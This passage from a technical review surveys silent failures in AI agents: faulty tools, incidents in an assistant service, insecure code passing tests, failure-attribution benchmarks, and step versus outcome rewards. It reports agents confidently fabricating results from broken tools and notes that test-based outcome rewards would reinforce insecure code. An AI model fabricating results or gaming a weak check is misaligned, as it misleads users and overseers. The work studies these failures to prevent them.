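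They also had the harness try to repair a failed count by calculating it another way. With the original faults, this gave the right count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. With the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks. The harness had produced 49 of these through repair and marked them as verified, so a user would have had even less reason to doubt them.

Agents can recover if the harness returns instructions for correcting the request. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Without a guard, agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a right one in 3.5%. When the harness rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and right counts rose to 70.8%. The full SilentGuard did no better than this check alone.

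The name check can't detect a bad value under a valid name. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format and the agent had only the name check, every answer was wrong. The full SilentGuard, which also changed the date to see whether the count changed, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%. But nearly all the other answers were "cannot be determined", because the agent still didn't have the right format.

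Sending every request twice did not help with these persistent faults, but on a separate set of tasks with faults that affected only the first call, it raised success to 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) similarly reports that a retry could correct a one-off fault in data-analysis agents, but that under repeated faults the agents continued to adopt wrong answers after checking them.

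Actions that change a database are harder to test with extra queries. In a set of airline customer-service tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. The booking tools accepted any well-formed command, even one that broke the airline's policy, because the policy existed only as text for the agent to read. The proposed remedy is again ordinary code outside the model, which checks each command against the policy before it runs.

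### Training a model to respond to the test

Training can make a model respond to a failed test even when no harness blocks its answer, but the result depends on what the model learns to do. Dip and colleagues trained small models on a catalogue that ignored the last filter, with the test's warning included in the input, then evaluated them on five new faults. The figures are for Phi-4-mini, which always chose its most likely output in one evaluation and sampled at random in the other, which covered only two of the new faults.

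| Training | Wrong answers on new faults, most likely output | Wrong answers on new faults, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| Examples of abstaining | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Examples of repairing the count | 45.3% | 90.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 59.4% |

All three kinds of training eliminated or nearly eliminated wrong answers on the fault used in training, so testing on that fault alone would hardly have distinguished them. Abstaining carried over to new faults because it is the right response to any fault that can't be corrected. A repair that recovers the count after one fault can produce another wrong number after a different fault.

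The trained models still needed the harness to run the test. When the API returned false but consistent results that passed the test, all of the models gave wrong answers every time.

### Errors that stay hidden in a running service

An experimenter who knows the right count can detect a wrong one immediately, but in a running service the error may last until someone notices it. The 22 incidents Wu reports show how this happens in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user news digests and other messages.

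The shortest incident lasted 13 hours. It began when the agent saved a note about a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the surrounding software reserves it for special instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the model answered every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another program removed before delivery. Each component worked as designed, but the user received no replies.

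In the longest, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied the backup job access. The operating system also blocked several diagnostic commands the operator used to investigate. These commands returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal. As with the people-search service, an empty reply could mean that there was nothing to find or that the search hadn't worked.

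In another incident, an error message became a news story in five steps:

1. A nightly job asked a language model to extract interesting developments from about 290 notes, and a second call combined the results into a digest.
2. A malformed character in one text cut a request short. The software that passed requests to the model returned an error with the code 400 and the words "Bad JSON", meaning that it couldn't read the request.
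3. A logging function wrote this error to the same output channel that the job used for its results. The job stored the error text as if it were a list of developments.
4. The model that wrote the digest found error messages where it expected news. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company that hosts AI models and data.
5. The system sent this analysis to the user as part of the usual digest.

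The most important repair was a single change to the script that sent log messages to a separate error channel. A check for error codes in the stored results could also have stopped the chain at step 3. By step 5, the text contained a coherent but false story, and a reader could have discovered the error only by checking the news elsewhere.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and considers it the most dangerous of five classes. The evidence for that ranking is limited. Only four of the 22 incidents belong to the class, and in one a simple script, not a language model, produced the false content. Eight incidents, including the longest, came from missed operational steps or faulty diagnosis. All 22 occurred in one system. Its operator, assisted by an AI model, built it, investigated the incidents and classified them without independent reviewers. The count also leaves out faults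 that nobody has noticed, so the longest delay could exceed 60 days.

Other agents also invent results in controlled tests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. The agents typically accepted the faulty data when they first saw it, before any retry. These percentages cover only runs with a fault, so they don't measure how common fabrication is in ordinary use.

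Several months later, in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate the work of the human reader who had found most of the incidents. The program uses simple rules to look for signs of earlier incidents, such as error codes in a news digest, and passes suspicious texts to a language model. The model must quote its evidence exactly, and the program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text.

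The reader caught all six known patterns in a test and raised no false alarms on four clean texts, but it missed all four patterns that were new to it. By then the collection had grown to 24 incidents, 16 of which had left nothing in the output for such a reader to find. The reader raised no alarms during 12 days of live operation. Wu rightly doesn't count this as a success, since there may have been nothing to find. The reader also produced ten silent failures during development. In one, the model reported that a text broke off in the middle, when the program had shown it only the beginning and end.

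### Security flaws in code that passes its tests

Coding agents usually have to write programs that pass a set of automatic tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws that such tests miss. Seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, attempted 150 security-related programming tasks in Python. After excluding runs that crashed or produced no valid output, the researchers had 1,030 traces.

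A program became a candidate silent failure if it passed both ordinary checks and failed at least one of the two security checks:

- the code has no syntax errors;
- it passes the available functional tests;
- a security scanner finds no serious flaw;
- a score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code stays below a set threshold.

This produced 252 candidates. After reading them, the researchers confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases as clear flaws, partial flaws or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28.

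The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't an estimate of the failure rate for coding agents in general. Bai and colleagues chose some of the tasks to find more examples of particular flaws, and GPT-4o-mini is much less capable than current models. The security checks will also have missed some flaws.

In nearly half of the failures, 82, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In one task, the original program built a system command from user-supplied text, which would let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless text, so the program passed. In another 52 cases, the agent introduced a new flaw, and in 36 its defence was too weak.

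Four of the seven systems divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. Bai and colleagues trace one omission through all three roles. The task was to write a program that returns a file the user names. A secure program must limit the user to one folder, because a name such as "../passwords" can otherwise lead to files elsewhere. The planner listed the steps for reading the file and formatting the reply, but did not mention this restriction. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder name without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the folder. The reviewer approved the program after confirming that it did everything in the plan.

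The table shows where each flaw first became visible in the trace.

| Origin of the flaw | Omission | Weak defence | New flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents: plan | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Several agents: design lacked a protection | 22 | 6 | 1 | 29 |
| Several agents: design added a flaw | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Several agents: code, without a review | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Several agents: other | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
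| One agent | 28 | 16 | 11 | 55 |

In the multi-agent systems, 87 of the 115 failures began in the plan or design and got past a reviewer. An engineer who correctly implements an incomplete plan passes on the omission, much as a model that adds the right number to a wrong total carries the error forward. People had to judge where each failure began, because the origin of a failure is hard to find in a trace.

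These figures don't measure how often the reviewers caught flaws. Every case in the collection had a flaw in the final program, so the table omits any flaw that a reviewer caught and had corrected. To measure that rate, Bai and colleagues would also have needed to count the flaws in the drafts.

The systems often made the same mistake. On 26 tasks, at least three of them produced the same type of flaw, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. This may be because the systems share a model, but they also worked from the same task descriptions and insecure code. Adding another reviewer based on the same model might therefore help less than adding a security scanner.

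All 170 programs passed the functional tests, so an outcome reward based on those tests would reinforce the insecure choices.

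## Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

Bai and colleagues had to read their agents' traces to find where each security flaw began. Failure attribution is an attempt to automate that work. A judge, usually a language model, receives the full log of a failed run and must identify the decisive error, which is the earliest uncorrected mistake that caused the run to fail.

A judge has more information than a monitor because it is told that the run failed and is sometimes also given the right answer. The Northfield log looks the same whether or not the agent picked the right account, but a judge can locate the error at step 3 if it is told which practice sent the email.

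### The Who&When benchmark

The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the logs, which are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to the other agents.

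In the benchmark, step *t* is a decisive error if the run would succeed after its action was replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed correctly from it. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs, discussing doubtful cases until they agreed. Their written guidelines don't quite match the definition of a decisive error. The experts had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. An earlier but less serious mistake by another agent could therefore meet the definition without being labelled.

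Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

The table shows how often GPT-4o named the labelled step.

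| Method | Short logs, right answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, right answer given | Long logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 14.2% is the average of the four step-by-step results. Averaging obscures that every method did worse than guessing on the short logs when it wasn't given the right answer. Naming the responsible agent was easier. GPT-4o named the right one in 51 to 55% of cases when it read the whole log at once.

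### Better scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several with step-by-step prompting on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, with 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long logs, with 39.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 got 11 right, one more than the newer Opus 5. Specialised methods have also improved. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 50.0% in its own tests for a method that first narrows the log down to candidate steps.

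A judge can score well without understanding the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents and found that a rule that always picks the last step matched the label in 67 to 96% of cases. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still reach the goal. Because no single action caused the failure, the label by convention marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best rule that ignores the content of the log.

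Another way to get reliable labels is to cause failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark Who&When Pro, which inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, but inserting an error can leave a pattern in the log that reveals its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time.

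Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99. The trained judges had evidently learned to look for the place where the reasoning stopped.

### Early errors are harder to find in one system

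*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Its logs record what each agent received as well as what it wrote. The inputs matter because an agent that was given wrong information may have reasoned correctly from it. A GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps reached a step accuracy of 30% with the full logs and 17% with the agents' outputs alone.

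They also sorted the failures by when the decisive error happened. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the early errors, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. The system had 91 failed runs, so if the three groups are equal in size, each contains only about 30. Even so, the 44-point difference between early and late errors is too large to be explained by chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and replanning. If the orchestrator divides the task wrongly at the start, the agents may work for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong, and by then the log contains many other steps that might have caused the failure. A late error, by contrast, tends to leave a contradiction or a failed command nearby in the log.

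The pattern did not appear in the other two systems. Accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout the run for Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for every task, and for SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. SWE-Agent's failures also began mostly in the early steps, so an early position doesn't by itself make an error hard to find. These results fit the explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it directly, as they could have by shortening Magentic-One's replanning cycles. A judge that tends to name late steps would also produce the pattern, although that tendency should have appeared in the other systems too.

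### Whether the judge's own network marks the faulty step

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still represent the right one internally. They gave the Who&When logs to seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the internal values at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these values, to distinguish faulty steps from others. On new logs, the probe's prediction for the faulty step was the one with the highest score.

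They also tried to improve the models' own answers. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which text to draw on, tended to focus on the faulty step. Their method, grafting, picks a step by a vote among these heads, then strengthens the signal for that step's number in the heads that write the answer. The table gives the range of step accuracy across the seven models.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
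|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. The grafting result supports this, because the improved answers come from the models' own attention. But both methods learned from labelled logs, while the prompted models did not. A probe can learn where errors usually occur in a log, or what wording usually goes with them, without identifying what went wrong. Zheng and colleagues compared the probe only with prompting. A classifier trained on the same logs but given only each step's position or words would be a fairer comparison.

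Xu and Gao's results show why that comparison matters. On AFTraj, another benchmark, a probe found 77.8% of inserted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones. A classifier that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% and 20.0%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural errors, finding 54.5% of them and 48.1% of the inserted ones. Differences between tasks may explain part of the probe's drop, since all the coding failures had inserted errors and the gap was much smaller on agent tasks alone. Who&When contains no inserted errors, so marks left by insertion can't explain the result there, but position and wording still could.

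The study also does not show whether large models have the same gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers on the short logs were more accurate than any of the seven probes.

### When two choices cause the failure together

Every benchmark so far rests on the assumption that a single step is at fault. Suppose that, in another billing run, the supplier's agent correctly identifies the customer. At step 10, it schedules the annual plan to start on the first of next month. At step 20, it cancels the monthly plan with immediate effect. Either choice would have been fine by itself, but together they leave the customer without a plan for two weeks, and the practice loses access to its software.

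Changing the agent's choice at either step 10 or step 20 would have made the run succeed, so both are decisive errors under the Who&When definition, and step 10 gets the label because it came first. But nothing was wrong with step 10 when the agent took it. Most people would probably blame step 20, because by then the agent had the information it needed to see the conflict.

TraceElephant instead defines the decisive error as the step at which failure becomes inevitable. This rules out step 10, but it doesn't clearly select step 20 either, since the agent could still have restored the monthly plan at step 21. Taken literally, the definition selects the moment when the last chance to repair the damage passed. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by considering each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check it, the decisive error is the failed check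 rather than the invention.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often failed customer-service runs had a point of no return, defined as the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks but about 2% for retail tasks. For the other failures, the step labelled as decisive is chosen by convention. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling every step that contributed to the failure.

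### Disagreement and the highest possible score

If experts disagree about the decisive error, a judge can't match all of them. Suppose that half of all experts would blame step 20, 30% would blame step 10 and 20% would blame some other step, and that the label comes from one expert at random. The best possible judge always names step 20 and is right half the time. Another expert would match the label with probability:

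0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A judge with a score of 38% on such logs would be as good as a human expert, though its score would look poor.

In practice, annotators seem to disagree considerably. In Who&When, they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. In TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement on the decisive step before any discussion was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If that figure counts only exact matches, two annotators named the same step in roughly two logs out of three. They then settled on a single label for each log through discussion, but a new expert might still choose differently.

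*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, concluding that the poor results on Who&When came mainly from requiring a single answer. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers then asked models to rank steps by how many experts would blame them. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

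That conclusion goes too far. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so three people who agreed on the worst mistake could still differ on many minor ones. Some steps that only one expert marked may also be errors that the other two missed. A ranking also gets partial credit for near misses, so good scores are easier to get. Disagreement among the experts can explain why no judge gets close to 100%, but not why GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on short logs.

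Missing information lowers the limit further. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, even a developer couldn't reliably find the error, because the logs leave out what the agents received. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for search agents, discards failures whose traces lack the evidence needed to explain them. This makes its labels more reliable but removes many of the failures that would be silent in practice.

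### Rerunning the step

Most of these labels rest on someone's opinion about what would have happened. The annotators of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for instance, judged whether correcting a step would have saved the run without trying the correction. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that tries it. It uses executed replay, the method Haiyue Zhang used to audit step scores in household tasks, but draws the new action from the agent's own model. For each step, it does the following:

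1. It restores the exact input the model had before that step, keeping all earlier actions as they were.
2. The same model chooses an action again, possibly a different one.
3. The run continues to the end, with the model making every later decision afresh.
4. After several repetitions, the tool calculates the share of bad outcomes and a confidence interval for the difference from the original run.

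A step's effect is how much restarting the run from that step reduces the probability of failure. A step can have a large effect without being the cause. Suppose a three-step run fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. After a failed run, restarting from step 2 lowers the probability of failure from 100% to 30%. Restarting from step 1 lowers it by the same amount, even though step 1 is irrelevant, because step 2 is also redone. Restarting from step 3 leaves it at 100%. Shah's rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which here is step 2.

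In the billing example, suppose the agent makes each of the two unlucky choices with probability 0.3 whenever it chooses again. If it restarts at step 10, it makes both choices again, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. If it restarts at step 20, the first choice stays in place, so the rate falls only to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The effects add up to 1.61, although the two choices together can't account for more than 0.91.

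To divide the responsibility, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. It starts with both choices open and fixes them at their original values one at a time, in every possible order:

- Fixing step 10 first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30, which adds 0.21.
- Fixing step 10 after step 20 raises the rate from 0.30 to 1, which adds 0.70.

The average is 0.455, and the calculation for step 20 is the same, so each choice gets half of the 0.91. In a synthetic test with this structure plus an irrelevant step, the tool's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In another test with a single planted cause, the latest-effect rule found the right step. These results show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known. Shah gives no score for logs from a real benchmark.

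The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 repetitions for every step of a 40-step run, the agent takes 20 × (40 + 39 + … + 1) = 16,400 steps. Computing the Shapley value exactly takes far more, since 40 steps have about a trillion combinations of fixed and open choices. Shah's tool estimates the value from a random sample of orderings of the steps and stops when it reaches a set budget.

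The environment must also be restorable. Rerunning the Northfield case on the live system would change more accounts and send more emails, so each repetition needs a fresh copy of the database and a simulated email service. Shah used mock tools and excluded real tools with side effects. Each repetition also needs a score, and in the Northfield case that score must depend on which account the agent changed.

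Letting the agent choose again can miss a mistake that it always makes, even with a perfect copy and a perfect scorer. If the agent picks the top account every time it sees the two Northfield practices, every repetition of step 3 fails the same way, and the measured effect is zero. The tool can force a different action, but then someone has to suggest the right alternative.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on more realistic runs. Their judge suggested up to three candidate steps, corrected the agent's input at each one and reran the system from there. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They watched only the next three steps after each correction, because longer reruns brought in too much random variation. They would therefore have missed a benefit that first appeared 20 steps later.

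## Choosing how to train and how to check

The seven cases share a wrong step that looked normal at the time. They differ in almost everything that matters for preventing it.

| Case | Hidden part | Delay | Could the system undo the error? | Training signal | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding long numbers | A carrying rule that stops working after some number of columns | Until someone tries a long enough carry | No | Input-output pairs, or traces of a correct program | Sums built to carry far |
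| Driving | How the copy behaves off the expert's path | Until the network drives by itself | Yes, until the car is in the ditch | An expert's recordings | Letting the network drive |
| Mazes | The clue the agent didn't fetch | The whole run | Only by walking back, at a cost | A reward at the end | The average score over many runs |
| Running sum | A wrong total that looks like any other | None for a program that redoes the sum | Yes, while all the words are still in the input | Next-word prediction, plus reinforcement learning for thinking models | A program that redid the sum |
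| Household tasks | Which step spoiled the run | Up to 50 steps | Usually | A score at the end, sometimes with step scores | The final score, then replay |
| Tool results | A tool that ignored part of a request or had stopped working | 13 hours to 60 days in one running service | Yes, until an answer or payment goes out | Mostly none for this task | Extra queries, or a puzzled user |
| Logs of failed agent runs | The information each agent received | Up to 130 steps | Often | Mostly none for this task | A known right answer, then experts or reruns |

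A fix for one of these errors can be useless against another. More laps of recorded driving did not stop the kart from falling, a longer memory did not help the agent in the long active maze, and repeating a query to a faulty API returned the same wrong count.

The right training or check depends on the cause of the error. If a rare input triggers the error, someone has to construct that input. If the system fails in an unfamiliar state, the training data must come from that state. When the reward arrives late, there should be fewer steps between an action and its score. When an observation is false, the system needs a second source to check it against.

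### What each kind of training needs

Supervised learning from an expert's steps works when the labels are correct, they cover the states the learner will reach, and the expert's choices depend only on information the learner also has. The last condition is easy to overlook because the labels can all be correct even when it isn't met. For example, the clerk who labelled the Northfield email recognised its sender, which the learner could not do.

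Reinforcement learning works without an expert, but it requires an outcome that reflects the error, some successful runs, and a delay short enough for the effect of an early choice to stand out from the noise of later steps. An untrained agent may succeed too rarely. If it gets each of 40 steps right 80% of the time, and a run succeeds only if every step is right, about one run in 7,500 succeeds. At 90% per step, about one in 68 does. Such low success rates are a good reason to begin with supervised training and switch to reinforcement learning once successes are common enough to compare.

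Training on an outcome score that misses the error is worse than having no signal, because it can favour the agent that makes the error. Suppose one email in ten matches two customers. One agent always picks the top account, which is wrong half the time, so it changes the wrong account in 5% of tasks. Another agent asks the customer which account to change and leaves 1% of tasks unfinished because the customer doesn't reply. If the scorer checks only for success messages, the first agent scores 100% and the second 99%, so training favours the first. If the scorer checks which account changed, the first scores 95% and the second 99%.

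### Scoring steps or scoring answers

Arithmetic word problems are useful for measuring such errors, because a model can write a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems and had people read the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each version of the model.

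One version learned by behaviour cloning, which means imitating solutions that people had written. Another started with only five worked examples in its prompt and learned from outcomes. It attempted each problem 96 times, a program kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trained on those. At test time, each system also wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions.

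| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcomes | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcomes | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
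| Human solutions, then outcomes | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained model had far more wrong steps behind its right answers. The exact rates are uncertain because the readers often disagreed. The outcome-trained model had a higher rate than the model trained on human solutions whether we count only steps that both readers called wrong (7.9% versus 4.8%) or steps that either reader called wrong (31.7% versus 18.0%).

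Surprisingly, the scores of the reward model trained on outcomes agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcomes it had learned to predict. Presumably, checking whether the steps make sense is the easiest way to predict whether the answer to a grade-school problem is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to their dataset.

The table also includes models trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. With majority voting, adding outcome training after training on human solutions cut wrong answers by about two points and barely changed hidden errors. Starting from human solutions instead of five examples reduced hidden errors much more, from 19.8% to 12.1%, or from 12.4% to 3.7% with the reward model. The sound reasoning therefore came mostly from the supervised stage. The best final accuracy came from training on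 human solutions followed by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% hidden errors. These are small differences between 2022 models on easy problems, so they are better evidence for putting supervised training first than for any particular figure.

A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on harder competition-style problems. They trained a reward model on 800,000 steps that people had labelled in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. On 234 problems from recent exams, the solution this model chose from 100 candidates was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

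The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with smaller models. They trained three kinds of small reward model on the same solutions. The first got a label for every step from the large step-trained reward model, the second got one label for the whole solution from that same large model, and the third got one label from a check of the final answer. Reward models with step labels did best at every amount of data. Those with whole-solution labels from the large model beat those with final-answer labels, because a final-answer check accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

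The experiment therefore separates two benefits that people often lump together: step labels locate the error, and a careful grader catches errors that a check of the answer misses. A better outcome check can also catch those errors, without step labels.

Uesato and colleagues had found hardly any difference in final answers between the two kinds of reward model (14.8% and 14.1% wrong). Lightman and colleagues suggest their result differed because they used a stronger base model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. Neither study tests these explanations separately. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. When Uesato and colleagues did both, the error rates were again close, at 12.9% with step labels and 12.7% with outcome labels.

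### Why the theories disagree

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that learning from outcomes can need exponentially more. Both proofs can be right because they assume different kinds of outcome.

Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome is the sum of a reward for each step. Someone who sees only the totals on many shopping receipts can work out the price of each item, as long as the baskets vary. Their method does the same with recorded runs. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then passes them to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. For a policy the data cover well, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of:

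*T*^1.5 × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

Here *T* is the number of steps, *n* the number of runs, |*R*| the number of candidate reward rules, and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy did. If each step offers two actions and the recorded policy picked at random, *C* is 2. A cruder analysis would compare whole runs, where the ratio for 40 steps is 2^40, or about a trillion. The proof's main achievement is that its bound avoids this larger ratio.

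The number of runs a learner needs can be large even if it grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that replacing step rewards with a noisy total multiplies the error by *T*, the number of steps, in the worst case. The learner then needs *T*² times as many runs to reach the same error. For 40 steps, that is 1,600 times as many, ignoring constant factors.

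They also prove that the polynomial guarantee disappears if a run counts as a success only when every step is right. The learner may then need on the order of 2^*T* runs, even if coverage is good and nothing in the environment is random. Take 40 steps with two options each, one right and one wrong, and data from an agent that chose at random. If the score is the number of right steps, the other 39 steps add a variance of 39 × 0.25 = 9.75. With *n* runs split evenly between the two options at a given step, the difference of 1 point equals two standard errors when:

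1 = 2 × √(4 × 9.75/*n*), so *n* = 156

If a perfect run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, only one run in a trillion scores 1 on average. A million runs would almost certainly all score 0, and no algorithm could learn from them which option is right at any step.

Emadi studies how an early step's effect fades on the way to the outcome. The proof measures how well the outcome distinguishes a good early step from a bad one with the χ²-divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each later step multiplies this divergence by at most a factor η between 0 and 1. If the divergence starts at Δ² and *d* steps follow, the number of runs needed for a given error level ε is at least:

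*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^*d* × Δ²)

Ignoring the small term in ε and solving for *d* gives the critical horizon, the farthest distance from which *n* outcomes can still reveal an error:

*d* ≤ ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

For a process that switches between a good and a bad state with probability *p* at each step, η = (1 − 2*p*)². With a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 55 steps if *p* is 5% and 285 steps if *p* is 1%. If nothing after the error can hide it, η is 1 and the horizon has no limit. The Northfield error was of this kind, so a scorer that checked which account had changed would have found it as easily after 4,000 steps as after 40. Task length is therefore a poor guide to whether outcome rewards will work.

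Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which worsens exponentially with the length of a process in which any step may fail. Ren and Xie's result seems to contradict this explanation, since their coverage is good.

The 40-step example suggests that the two explanations describe the same difficulty. If the state also records whether every step so far has been right, the outcome is an ordinary reward on the last step, as Jia and colleagues require. But the state "all 40 right" then appears in only about one in a trillion runs, so *C* is about a trillion. Without that record, *C* stays at 2, but the outcome is no longer a sum of per-step rewards.

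Scoring a run in several parts helps in the same circumstances. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each run into *m* equal segments and scores each one. Using more segments hardly speeds up learning when each score is a sum, but when each is a yes-or-no verdict, the bound on the learner's losses contains the factor exp(*Tr*/2*m*), where *r* is the largest possible reward per step. If *Tr* is 20, that factor is about 22,000 with one segment and 12 with four. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that this exponential dependence is unavoidable. For agents that also have to explore, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems where methods that work with feedback on each step fail with feedback on the outcome alone.

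If training rewards the number of correct steps, a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 out of 100 but completes only 37% of its 100-step runs without an error. Rewarding only perfect runs targets error-free runs directly, but weakens the training signal. If each of *T* steps is independently right with probability *p*, a small improvement in *p* raises the expected number of correct steps by *T* times that improvement, and the chance of a perfect run by about *Tp*^(*T*−1) times it. For 100 steps, the second increase is 0.6% as large as the first when *p* is 95%, and 91% as large when *p* is 99.9%.

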